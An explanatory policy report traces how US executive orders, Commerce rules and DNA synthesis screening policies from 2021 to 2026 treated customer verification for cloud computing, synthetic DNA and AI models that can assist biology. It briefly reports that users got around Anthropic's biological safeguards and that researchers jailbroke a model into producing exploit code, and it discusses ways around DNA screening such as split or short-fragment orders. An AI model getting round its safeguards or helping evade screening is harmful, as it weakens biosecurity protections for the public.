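# How US government policy has treated customer verification for AI that can assist biology

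## What customer verification means and which rules existed before October 2023

Customer verification, or know-your-customer (KYC), means checking who a customer is and, in biology, whether the customer has a legitimate use for the product. It is one proposed safeguard for artificial intelligence (AI) systems that can assist with advanced biology, because the same help could speed up work on a vaccine or a weapon. US federal policy has dealt with customer verification mostly in two related markets, cloud computing and synthetic DNA, and the rules for both began before the government had any policy on AI and biology.

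### How AI bears on biological risk

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, learn from broad data and can answer questions on many subjects, including biology. Biological AI models, called biological design tools in many policy papers, learn mainly from biological data such as DNA or protein sequences. A well-known example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explained in a blog post on the October 2023 AI executive order that chatbots and biological AI models carry different risks. A malicious person might use a chatbot to gather information and plan an attack. They might use a biological AI model to design a new pathogen or toxin, or to alter a known sequence slightly so that it becomes more dangerous but no longer matches any on a list of prohibited sequences.

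Neither kind of model makes anything physical. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) points out that someone still has to synthesize a design and test it to learn whether it works, and some designs will fail. For this reason, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) treats DNA synthesis, the step where a digital sequence becomes genetic material, as the main chokepoint. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports two objections from specialists who doubt that this chokepoint matters so much. They say that there are many other ways to get a pathogen, and that building one from ordered DNA takes hands-on skill that is hard to write down. The second objection is weaker to the extent that a model can raise a novice's skills, which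 people in the field call uplift.

### Two checks, and three places to make them

Customer verification in biology consists of an identity check, which establishes who the customer is, and a legitimacy check, which establishes whether the customer has a good reason to want this particular product. It matters which of the two a policy requires, because a passport proves identity but is almost no help in establishing legitimacy.

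A seller could make these checks when a customer rents computing power to train a model, uses a finished model, or buys synthetic DNA. For example, a biologist at a small company in Lisbon might want to redesign a protein from the outer shell of a virus as a first step toward a vaccine.

She begins by renting servers from a US cloud company to train her own biological AI model. The industry term for renting out computing power and storage on which customers run their own software is Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS). The cloud company can learn her name, payment details, the internet addresses she logs in from and how much computing she uses. It learns much less about her purpose, because she chooses the software and the data. If she rents through a Portuguese reseller instead, the US company may know only the reseller.

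Next she asks a chatbot how to grow the protein in cells. The AI company could learn a good deal from her questions about what she is trying to do, but it may know only her email address and payment card details. Knowing a user's profession is not enough either. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that people had got around its biological safeguards, including those meant to keep out users in certain regions. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic described these people as working scientists and did not say they intended harm. If the biologist downloads a model and runs it on her own machine, its developer sees neither her name nor her questions.

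Finally she orders the DNA. The supplier needs the exact sequence to make the DNA and a delivery address to ship it. It can compare the sequence with those of known pathogens and call her company's biosafety officer, but it cannot see how she arrived at the design. The comparison might also miss a novel sequence from a biological AI model, a weakness that the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has acknowledged.

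### Executive Order 13984 and foreign users of US cloud services

Federal policy on cloud customers began on January 19, 2021, the last full day of Donald Trump's first term, with the White House's *Executive Order 13984* (2021). The order was aimed at foreign hackers who rented US servers, used them to steal data or target critical infrastructure, then moved to other servers and destroyed the evidence before investigators could obtain it through legal process. O'Brien (2021), then Trump's national security advisor, said in a statement that abuse of US cloud services had played a role in "every cyber incident during the last four years", but the statement names only two examples, the intrusions at the companies FireEye and SolarWinds.

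The order gave the Commerce Department 180 days to propose regulations that would make US cloud providers verify the identity of any foreign person who opens an account. Providers would have to keep a record of:

- the customer's name, address and national identification number;
- the means and source of payment, down to a card number or a cryptocurrency wallet address;
- an email address and telephone number;
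- the internet address behind each login, with its date and time.

The order also required Commerce to propose rules for "special measures." These would let the department prohibit or restrict accounts for particular foreign persons, or for customers in particular foreign jurisdictions, after finding a pattern of malicious use. Commerce could exempt providers that followed good security practices.

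The president issued the order under emergency economic powers. It bound the Commerce Department immediately, but it would bind cloud companies only once the department issued a final rule.

The order doesn't mention AI or biology, and its definitions would have suited neither. It counts anyone located in the United States as a US person, so the identity check doesn't cover a foreign student renting servers from a Boston apartment. It defines malicious cyber-enabled activities as those that compromise computers, networks or the information on them, which excludes designing a toxin on a rented server. The check also covers only identity, so the Lisbon biologist would have to provide her national identification number, but nobody would have to ask her what the computing was for.

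The Department of Commerce did not meet the 180-day deadline. In September 2021 it published *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), an advance notice, which an agency uses to get public comment before it proposes a rule. The department asked whether providers could check foreign customers without, in practice, checking everyone. It also asked whether providers knew the true users behind their resellers, what it would cost to trace them, and whether European privacy law would interfere with the record-keeping. Finally, it asked whether it should audit providers or step in only after an attack.

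Nearly two years later, in July 2023, the White House's *National Cybersecurity Strategy Implementation Plan* gave Commerce a new date, the fourth quarter of fiscal year 2023. That quarter ended on September 30, again without a proposed rule. Commerce did not propose the rule until January 2024.

### The Health Department's guidance for DNA suppliers

Worry about mail-order DNA goes back further. In 2002 scientists in New York State built a working poliovirus from synthetic genetic material, without starting from a live virus. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* ordered a short fragment of the smallpox genome to a London house under an invented company name. Later that year a federal advisory board recommended common, mandatory standards for screening orders and vetting customers, and proposed tying federal research money to the use of suppliers that complied.

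The government chose voluntary guidance. According to Epstein and colleagues, officials wanted something they could update as the science advanced, and guidance needed no new regulator. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gives another reason in its *Frequently Asked Questions*: US regulations would have covered only US suppliers, but the market has suppliers worldwide.

HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010) recommends that suppliers screen both the DNA and the customer for every order. Suppliers should compare the DNA with the sequences of pathogens and toxins that federal law already controls. They should collect the customer's full name, contact details, billing and shipping addresses and any institutional affiliation, and check the name against government lists of sanctioned or blocked parties. They should also watch for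 "red flags", such as a customer who has no connection to the life sciences or who asks for a false label on the package.

The supplier should check further if a red flag appears or the order contains a sequence of concern, which in the 2010 text means only a sequence from one of those federally controlled pathogens or toxins. It should ask what the DNA is for and confirm the order with a biosafety officer, supervisor or laboratory director. If the buyer has no institution, the supplier should look up the buyer's past publications or, if there are none, ask for references. If doubts remain, it should contact the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). Some commenters on the draft asked for a list of approved customers. HHS refused because new legitimate customers appear all the time and companies would have had to share their customer lists.

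On October 13, 2023, HHS replaced this document with its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023), which applied to both DNA and RNA, in single or double strands. The new guidance kept the identity check for every order. It now called for the legitimacy check whenever a customer ordered a sequence of concern or bought a benchtop synthesizer, a machine that makes DNA or RNA in the customer's own laboratory. No outside supplier sees what such a machine makes, so HHS also asked manufacturers to build in sequence screening and a way to authenticate users.

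The new guidance widened the first trigger too. Suppliers were to begin with sequences from regulated pathogens and toxins and, as soon as practical, add any sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity. They were to screen stretches of 200 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA or RNA) at first and 50 within three years. HHS also encouraged them to look for dangerous sequences that a customer had split into short pieces across several orders. But HHS shortened the minimum period for keeping records from eight years to three.

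Buyers can prove their legitimacy with evidence such as a research plan, a grant number, a publication history, a business license or a record of internal safety review. HHS told suppliers to rely on professional information and ask for personal details only as needed to establish a unique identity. HHS's *Companion Guide to Assist in Implementing the Recommendations of the Screening Framework* (2023) describes several invented customers, including a hobbyist with no institution who orders hundreds of short DNA pieces to her home address. The supplier notices that some of them would join to form genes from plum pox virus, which infects fruit trees, and asks her to explain. She says she is working on data storage in DNA and sends her research plan, several journal articles and a newspaper clipping about her part in a synthetic biology competition. The supplier fills the order. Lack of an employer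 therefore does not disqualify a buyer, but the outcome depends on the reviewer's judgment.

HHS also foresaw the weakness that people could use biological AI models to exploit. It warned that a malicious customer might engineer a toxic protein with a novel sequence that matches nothing in any database. It suggested that suppliers develop software to predict what such a sequence does, but did not suggest any check on the people who design the sequences.

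### What the law required in October 2023

The guidance was voluntary, and Epstein and colleagues note that the 2010 version did not bind even scientists with federal grants. They also cite a 2015 report by the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research organization, which found that voluntary compliance was widespread. Most commercial suppliers had committed to screening through an industry body, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, but CSET observed that some had not. A buyer rejected by one company could try a company outside the consortium.

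Some binding laws already applied to DNA suppliers before October 2023. Under the federal select agent rules, a supplier had to register with the government to make DNA that counted as a controlled agent, such as a genome that can produce certain infectious viruses. It also needed approval to transfer that DNA. Export rules required a license to send many pathogen genes abroad. These laws apply to listed organisms and their genes, so they don't cover most DNA orders.

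In mid-October 2023, no federal rule required a cloud company to verify the Lisbon biologist's identity before renting US servers to her. A DNA supplier that followed the guidance would have confirmed her identity. If her viral protein came from a regulated virus, the supplier would also have asked about her purpose and might have needed an export license.

The chatbot company had no comparable instructions, even voluntary ones. None of the federal documents described here recommended or required that AI developers find out who was using their models for biology, or why. Sanctions law barred the company, like any US business, from dealing with people on the Treasury Department's blocked list, but that law is unrelated to biology. As late as November 2026, the Congressional Research Service reported that no federal legislation had established broad regulatory authority over AI, in the biological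 sciences or in general.

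## Executive Order 14110 and the agencies' follow-up, October 2023 to January 2025

On October 30, 2023, seventeen days after HHS updated its guidance for DNA suppliers, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Most of the order concerns neither biology nor customer checks. The parts that do would have extended identity checks on foreign cloud customers, required AI developers to report on their most powerful models, and tied federal research money to DNA screening.

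### Foreign cloud customers and their resellers

Executive Order 13984 had already directed the Commerce Department to make US cloud companies identify their foreign customers, but the department hadn't yet proposed a rule. The new order directed the department to propose two further requirements. Cloud companies would have to report any foreign person who used their servers to train a very large AI model that could help with cyberattacks, and make sure that their foreign resellers verified the identity of any foreign person who opened an account.

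Under the reseller requirement, the Lisbon biologist could no longer avoid an identity check by renting US servers through a Portuguese company. The reseller would keep almost the same records on her as Executive Order 13984 required of US providers, including her name, her address and the internet address used for each login. It would also have to pass on reports of large training runs, and the US company would have to stop supplying it if it didn't.

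Biden justified these measures as a response to hacking, relying on the national emergency over "significant malicious cyber-enabled activities" that President Barack Obama had declared in 2015. The order kept Executive Order 13984's definition of a foreign person, so a foreign student renting servers while living in Boston was still exempt.

### The proposed rule of January 2024

On January 29, 2024, Commerce combined the instructions from both orders in a single proposed rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, announced it in the press release *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024). The release compares the proposal with know-your-customer rules in other industries, which help companies spot risks such as fraud, theft and support for terrorism. The bureau described the target as foreign malicious cyber actors and did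 not mention biology.

Each US provider would need a written customer identification program. The Department of Commerce explained in its notice that providers would collect basic details from every prospective customer to find out who was foreign, but would have to verify only the foreign ones. If the customer was a company, providers would also check any individual who exercised substantial control over it or owned at least 25 percent of it. The department left out the national identification number that Executive Order 13984 had called for, because public feedback had persuaded it that verifying these numbers would be unnecessary and too burdensome.

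AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, has the full text under the title *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. Providers could use documents, other methods or both to verify a customer's identity, as long as they reached a "reasonable belief" that they knew who the customer really was. Their programs would have to set out when they would refuse, restrict or close an account if they couldn't reach that belief. They would keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it, and certify their programs to Commerce every year. A violation could cost a company $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Willful violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

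A company could ask Commerce for an exemption from the identity checks if it set up a program to detect and stop abuse of its servers, for example by watching accounts for suspicious activity. It would still have to report large training runs.

Those reports would have been due within 15 days. They would have identified the foreign customer and given the estimated number of computing operations, the expected start and end dates, and some details of training and cybersecurity practices. The required details did not include the model's purpose, although the bureau could have asked follow-up questions about national security concerns. The proposed text mentions biological weapons only in a definition of "dual-use foundation model" copied from the order. To trigger a report, a model also had to have capabilities that could aid malicious cyber activity, such as finding software vulnerabilities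 or spreading disinformation, so a model that could only design toxins would not have counted.

### Objections and the fate of the rule

Commerce took comments until April 29, 2024. Many came from the industry, and the most basic complaint was that identity checks wouldn't stop hackers. Eleven trade associations argued in a joint letter, CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024), that malicious customers were unlikely to give their real details. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents web hosts, data centers and cloud companies, quoted a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications. The committee had concluded in September 2023 that the checks "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse by foreign actors and might cause friction with allies. Its members came from the industry, so it was not neutral, but it's hard to dispute that a professional hacker can get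 a stolen identity. The checks would do more against people with less skill or money.

The coalition also thought the rule would reach much further than Commerce expected. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a law firm's summary, the department estimated that the rule would directly affect about 25 core providers and, at the high end, almost 2,000 resellers as well. The coalition replied that the definition of IaaS was vague enough to cover ordinary products such as blogging platforms, and that a company can't be sure which customers are foreign without checking all of them.

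The two sides also disagreed widely about cost. According to the coalition, Commerce had estimated that each check would take 20 minutes and cost $39, but a survey of global banks had found that their know-your-customer reviews took 31 to 210 days and cost $500 to $4,500. Banks investigate much more than a customer's identity, so the comparison is loose, but $39 still looks optimistic for checking a company with several foreign owners.

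Privacy groups had different worries. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* warned that the rule would create large collections of personal data, which governments could demand and hackers could steal. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *CDT Comments on Commerce Dept. KYC NPRM* (2024) made the same point and added that the rule would also hurt Americans, who would have to prove that they were exempt. It argued that a driver's license wouldn't be enough, since foreign visitors can get one, and that providers would end up asking for passports or green cards. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because the proposed definition of a US person included anyone located in the United States, whatever their citizenship.

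The Center for Democracy & Technology's legal objection was more serious. The Stored Communications Act protects the customer records of companies that store or process data for the public, and the government generally needs a subpoena, court order or warrant to get them. Commerce proposed that cloud companies hand over such records automatically whenever a foreign customer trained a large model. The group argued that the president's general emergency powers could not override such a specific law. It accepted that the identity checks did not raise this problem, because the companies would keep those records rather than send them to the government.

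The trade associations wanted Commerce to handle the AI reports separately. They pointed out that cloud companies don't readily have information about how their customers train AI models. This lack of information would also hamper any attempt to use cloud companies as a safeguard in biology.

Several commenters preferred the exemption to the rule itself. The associations asked Commerce to put more weight on programs to deter abuse, and the Institute for Security and Technology also saw potential in them in *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024). The institute wanted companies to have time to build such a program, a clear list of what the program must contain, and due process before Commerce could revoke an exemption.

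Some commenters asked for narrower definitions and others wanted Commerce to drop the disclosure requirements entirely, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*. The law firm still expected a final rule. A March 2025 copy of AGORA lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, and Commerce appears to have neither finalized nor withdrawn it by December 2026.

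The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is a newer export control regulation, though it is easy to confuse with a final version of the earlier proposal. It took effect in November 2026 and requires data centers, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including who owns or controls them. Its purpose is to stop companies headquartered in China and other countries of concern from renting large amounts of advanced computing abroad. The bureau also lists weapons of mass destruction among the dangers, but a small company in Lisbon with no owner headquartered in those countries would not be the regulation's target.

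### The reporting thresholds and a worked example

The order's requirements for AI developers dealt more with biology. Biden used the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defense, to have Commerce collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models." These are powerful general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. One of the order's examples is a model that makes it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make or obtain biological weapons.

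Companies had to report what training they planned, who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers that determine how a trained model responds), and how they protected those weights from theft. They also had to share the results of safety tests, including any tests of whether the model could help people outside governments develop or use biological weapons.

Until Commerce wrote its own criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For a model trained primarily on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The order gives no reason for the difference, but biological AI models usually need far less computing than chatbots, so a single threshold of 10²⁶ would not have covered them.

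The lower threshold is hard to reconcile with the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, which must be trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters and be useful in a wide range of contexts. A model trained only on DNA might meet none of these conditions. The drafters evidently meant to include some such models, because the lower threshold would otherwise have had no purpose, but a developer could have argued that its model fell outside the definition. The order's safety provisions also never use the term "biological design tool," referring instead to models trained on "biological sequence data" or "biological data."

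The cloud provisions had their own threshold, with no lower figure for biology. Until Commerce decided otherwise, a cloud company would report a foreign customer's model only if training it took more than 10²⁶ operations and took place on a cluster of closely connected machines with a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations per second.

Suppose a company in Boston trains a model on DNA sequences with 2 × 10²⁴ operations. This is 20 times the threshold for biological models, so the company has to report to Commerce if the definition covers its model. If the Lisbon biologist trains an identical model on rented US servers, the cloud company has nothing to report, because the model uses only one-fiftieth of the computing that would trigger a cloud report. A cluster running at 10²⁰ operations per second could train this model in about five and a half hours, but would take more than eleven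 days to train one at the cloud threshold.

If Commerce had finalized its rule, the cloud company would have verified the biologist's identity because she was a foreign customer, whether she rented the servers for biology or to run an online shop.

If both companies put their models online for anyone to use, neither would have to find out who the users were or what they wanted. The Boston company could mention user checks in its report as a measure it had taken to meet safety objectives, but the order did not require such checks. For models that people could download and run themselves, the order only directed Commerce to consult the public and report to the president on risks, benefits and possible regulation.

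### Studies and guidance on AI and biology

The order came closest to addressing who could use AI models when it told the Department of Homeland Security to evaluate, within 180 days, how people might misuse AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The department had to consult AI companies, academics and outside testers, then report to the president on which types of model might be dangerous and recommend ways of "regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication, or use of these models." The word "use" left room for a recommendation to vet users, but the order listed only safety evaluations and guardrails as measures to include. Recommendations alone could not bind AI companies.

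The Department of Energy had 270 days to draw up a plan for tools that would test whether AI models could produce outputs that posed biological and other threats. It also had to develop guardrails to reduce those risks. These measures focus on a model's outputs. They could make a model safer for everyone, but they don't help a developer decide whether a particular virologist should get an answer that the model refuses to give to others.

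The order also directed the Department of Defense to commission a study from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine on how AI could increase biological risks, including through models trained on biological data, and how it could reduce them. The study also had to consider the security implications of using government-held pathogen data to train AI. A separate provision required agencies to review their own data for information that could help someone make biological weapons. Withholding dangerous data also controls access, but it affects model developers more than users.

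The order directed NIST to write guidance and benchmarks for testing AI capabilities that could cause harm, including in biosecurity. In October 2024, NIST asked for public comment on the safety of chemical and biological AI models. In January 2025, it published a new draft of AI 800-1, its guidance on the misuse of powerful models. Neither document could require developers to verify users, since a request for comment imposes no duties and the guidance was voluntary.

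### The DNA screening framework of April 2024

The order connected AI, biology and customer verification in its provisions on synthetic DNA. The stated reason was that AI's capabilities could substantially increase the risk that someone would misuse synthetic nucleic acids. The customer check applied to people who bought the DNA, but not to people who only used an AI model to design a sequence.

Biden gave OSTP, the White House science office, 180 days to write a screening framework for suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids, and OSTP issued it in April 2024. The framework was to include a way to keep identifying sequences that could threaten national security, standard methods for screening orders, checks on the customers who wanted those sequences, and a process for reporting suspicious activity to law enforcement. Much of this was already in the HHS guidance, which Biden had directed OSTP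 to draw on where appropriate.

The pressure to comply was new. Every federal agency that funded life-sciences research was to require, as a condition of funding, that scientists buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that followed the framework. The government didn't need a new law for this, because it was setting terms for its own money. Suppliers that wanted to sell to federally funded laboratories would have a strong commercial reason to screen their customers. But a privately funded company could still buy from a supplier that didn't screen, and so could the Lisbon biologist if she had no US grant.

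The framework relied on attestation, in which a supplier states that it follows the rules. This takes little effort, but it doesn't show that the screening works. To address this, the order asked NIST to work with industry on technical standards and on methods for assessing whether suppliers met them. It also told Homeland Security to develop a way to stress-test the screening and report the results every year, including any recommendations for improving customer checks.

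### What ended on January 20, 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. This ended the order's instruction to collect reports from AI developers, including the threshold of 10²³ operations for biological models. It also ended the order's instructions to require reports from cloud providers on large training runs and identity checks by foreign resellers. Neither requirement had taken effect, because Commerce had not finalized its rule.

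Trump left Executive Order 13984, which he had signed four years earlier, in place. Commerce therefore still had instructions to make US cloud companies identify their foreign customers, but the AI provisions of its proposed rule were based on Executive Order 14110, which was no longer in force. The National Academies study went ahead and came out in 2025.

The DNA screening framework also survived the order's revocation because it was a separate OSTP document. It remained the main federal statement on who should check the buyers of synthetic DNA until the government replaced it in 2026.

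## The second Trump administration, January 2025 to December 2026

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office, but his administration kept the order's condition that recipients of federal research money buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that check their customers. On May 5, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14292, "Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research," which gave the government 90 days to revise or replace the 2024 screening framework. *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, a commentary from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (Hopkins 2025), noted that the new order renewed the funding condition and also provided for enforcement.

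The deadline passed in early August 2025 without a new framework. HHS's preparedness office, ASPR, posted a notice on its web page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that agencies would revise or replace the 2024 framework. The agencies took another 15 months to do so.

### The AI Action Plan

On July 23, 2025, shortly before that deadline, the White House published America's AI Action Plan (full text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). The plan is mostly about removing obstacles for AI companies, and it criticizes Executive Order 14110 for foreshadowing "an onerous regulatory regime." It recommends actions to federal agencies and places no direct duties on companies. Its biosecurity page has three items, which Hopkins quotes or paraphrases.

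The first would require every institution with federal funding for scientific research to use DNA suppliers and synthesis machines with "robust nucleic acid sequence screening and customer verification procedures." It also calls for enforcement in place of voluntary attestation. The customers here are people who buy DNA or the machines that make it, not scientists who only ask a chatbot about a virus.

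The second item directs OSTP to bring government and industry together to help suppliers share data, so that they can spot "potentially fraudulent or malicious customers," again meaning buyers of DNA. The item addresses split ordering, in which someone divides a dangerous sequence into fragments, orders them from different companies and joins them afterwards. HHS had already encouraged suppliers to look for pieces spread across several orders, but a supplier can search only the orders it receives. Hopkins observed that suppliers could not tell whether a fragment would combine with one ordered from a competitor, and that the 2024 framework had not fully solved this.

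Sharing data about a customer's orders can reveal confidential research. HHS rejected a list of approved customers in 2010 partly because of a similar concern. Hopkins proposed that NIST designate a third party to run a database of suspicious orders. Suppliers would report to the database but could not see what customers had ordered elsewhere. It would probably need funding from Congress.

Under the third item, CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, would work with national security agencies and research institutions to build and maintain evaluations of AI models for national security risks, including biological ones. Another part of the plan has CAISI evaluate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, in partnership with their developers. Such tests can show that a model gives dangerous help, but they don't identify the people who ask for it.

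Hopkins also wanted CAISI to offer evaluations to the developers of a very small number of biological AI models. The largest such model at the time was Evo 2, released in February 2025, which took 2.25 × 10²⁴ computing operations to train. That is more than 22 times the threshold at which Executive Order 14110 had required a report on a biological model. Because that order had been revoked, CAISI would need developers to agree to have their models tested.

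The guide also contains a proposal much closer to verifying AI users. Hopkins recommended controlled access to model outputs that increase pandemic risk, and described a system for biological data that would limit the most sensitive material to people who had proved their identity or held accreditation. The plan's biosecurity items include neither idea. The plan does recommend secure computing environments for controlled access, but only to restricted federal data. It also encourages open models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's knowledge, and leaves each developer to decide whether to release one.

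### The DNA screening policy of November 2026

By August 2026 the administration was reviving biosecurity work it had cut, amid fears that AI could enable biological attacks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*. On November 5 the White House finally issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening to replace the 2024 framework.

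The policy covers anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding, directly or through another recipient. They must buy synthetic DNA, synthetic RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified "Adherent Suppliers." HHS will publish a list of these suppliers in coordination with the Department of Agriculture, as CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions, explains. To qualify, a supplier must do the following, alone or jointly with other companies:

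- send every order of 50 or more nucleotides to a screener that NIST has verified;
- carry out know-your-customer verification;
- report flagged orders to federal authorities;
- keep screening records and customer interactions for at least eight years.

HHS's earlier voluntary guidance had included both the 50-nucleotide threshold and the eight-year record-keeping period. The Congressional Research Service says the suppliers verify the "legitimacy" of customers, so a passport alone should not be enough.

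The main change is that suppliers can no longer qualify just by saying they comply. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological security, describes how this will work. NIST will write the standards for screening and verification, and maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them. It will also test screeners and suppliers by acting as an adversary would. Screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report concerns they could not resolve.

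The 2024 framework covered the sale of benchtop synthesizers. The new policy also requires the machines to block any job that a verified screener has not authorized, and NIST must verify the conditions for any limited offline use. These stricter rules partly close a gap that HHS identified in 2023.

The penalties apply to the institutions that receive federal funding. The policy ties compliance to federal payment decisions under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. After a violation, an institution can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have good reason to control purchases centrally. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days and reach full force in October 2027.

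Suppose the Lisbon biologist joins a vaccine project at a US university and receives part of its federal grant. She would have to buy her viral DNA from an Adherent Supplier, which would have to verify her. If her own company pays for the same DNA, the policy lets her buy it from anyone. The policy doesn't require a check in either case when she uses an AI model to design the sequence.

### Objections to the screening policy

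NTI thinks the system is workable but too narrow, because it leaves out privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. The policy partly addresses this by calling for implementation that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders," but NTI points out that no enforcement mechanism supports this goal. A company that sells to both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen them all, but one with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and a buyer with bad intentions could look for such a company.

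*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese-language account of a *Science* article, reports that Kevin Esvelt of MIT raised the same problem but hoped the policy would push companies to screen everyone. Esvelt welcomed the policy overall and expected it to make misuse harder, especially if screening reached skilled people acting alone. But some of its key terms were still vague, and someone could order many fragments shorter than 50 nucleotides from different suppliers and join them. Joining them takes more work than ordering a whole gene, so the minimum length is still an obstacle, but the reporting rules help little here because screeners can't flag orders they never receive.

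Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed to other ways around the policy. It applies only in the United States, and people can modify existing DNA without ordering a new sequence. The controls on benchtop synthesizers cover new machines, but many older ones are already in laboratories. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy these back or offer trade-ins but does not require it. Gronvall considered screening necessary but also wanted more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in a pandemic whether or not it was deliberate.

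Drew Endy of Stanford called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, 王 reports. But Endy worried that NIST has a great deal to do in a short time and may not get the money. This could be the most immediate problem, because the policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding," and a supplier can't qualify without a NIST-verified screener. A delay at NIST could therefore hold up the whole system. Esvelt also expected much more work for biosafety officers at research institutions.

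NTI wants Congress to extend screening to all buyers, partly because a later administration could revise the policy. Several bills would extend screening this way, and major US synthesis companies have endorsed legislation that covers the whole domestic market.

These changes would not necessarily affect AI developers. The White House considered the convergence of AI and biology when it wrote the policy, but the Congressional Research Service interprets the policy as placing duties on DNA suppliers and their customers and "not necessarily" on developers of biological design tools or the AI models that support them.

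### Computational research under the July 2026 policy

Executive Order 14292 also led to the Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research, which the White House issued in July 2026 to replace 2024 rules on research that could produce more dangerous pathogens. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes the three principles given by Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health: some research is too risky to pursue; the whole biomedical research enterprise must assess and monitor risks; and researchers, institutions and funders will be accountable for evaluating and reporting high-risk work.

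The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even the development of models and software that others could use to design new biological agents. The Congressional Research Service notes one exception, for work that involves an "entity of concern," such as a country of concern. If researchers use computer modeling to design a more dangerous virus and then plan to make it, the policy applies when making the virus would meet its definition of dangerous gain-of-function research.

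This exception depends on who takes part in the research, so an institution would need to know its partners. That requirement is much narrower than verifying the users of a finished model. A US laboratory could train a biological AI model and put it online without breaching the prohibition, as long as no entity of concern took part.

### Executive Order 14409 and voluntary model reviews

The administration's main order on powerful AI models dealt with hacking. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to let the government examine new models for 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners," such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Participation is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that agencies would use classified tests of models' cyber capabilities to decide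 which models the order covers.

A model that was very good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would therefore fall outside the order's definition. Executive Order 14110 had listed help with biological weapons as an example of a dangerous capability. The tasks in the new order include sharing information about software vulnerabilities and prosecuting cybercrime that uses AI, but not verifying users before they get access to a model.

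### The June 2026 directive on two Anthropic models

Ten days later, on June 12, the government did restrict who could use particular AI models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a license before exporting Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 or giving any foreign person access to either, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had released both on June 9, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for a small group of partners working on cyber defense. The two shared one underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards.

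Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the department tell a single company that it needs an export license. US export rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the directive also applied to foreigners in the United States. The foreign student in Boston, who was exempt from the identity checks proposed for cloud customers, could not lawfully use Fable 5, although the directive did not bar an American who wanted to cause harm.

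The letter's stated reason was the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog called it odd that Commerce had relied on a regulation about military-intelligence uses by a defined set of users. The directive covered foreigners of every nationality.

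Anthropic complained the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon researchers had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to produce code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic reported that weaker models could do the same. The company had an interest in playing down the finding, but it also said that CAISI researchers had tested its safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

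The known concerns were hacking and foreign military intelligence. Biology does not appear in these accounts, but foreign biologists still lost access because the directive applied to all uses of the models.

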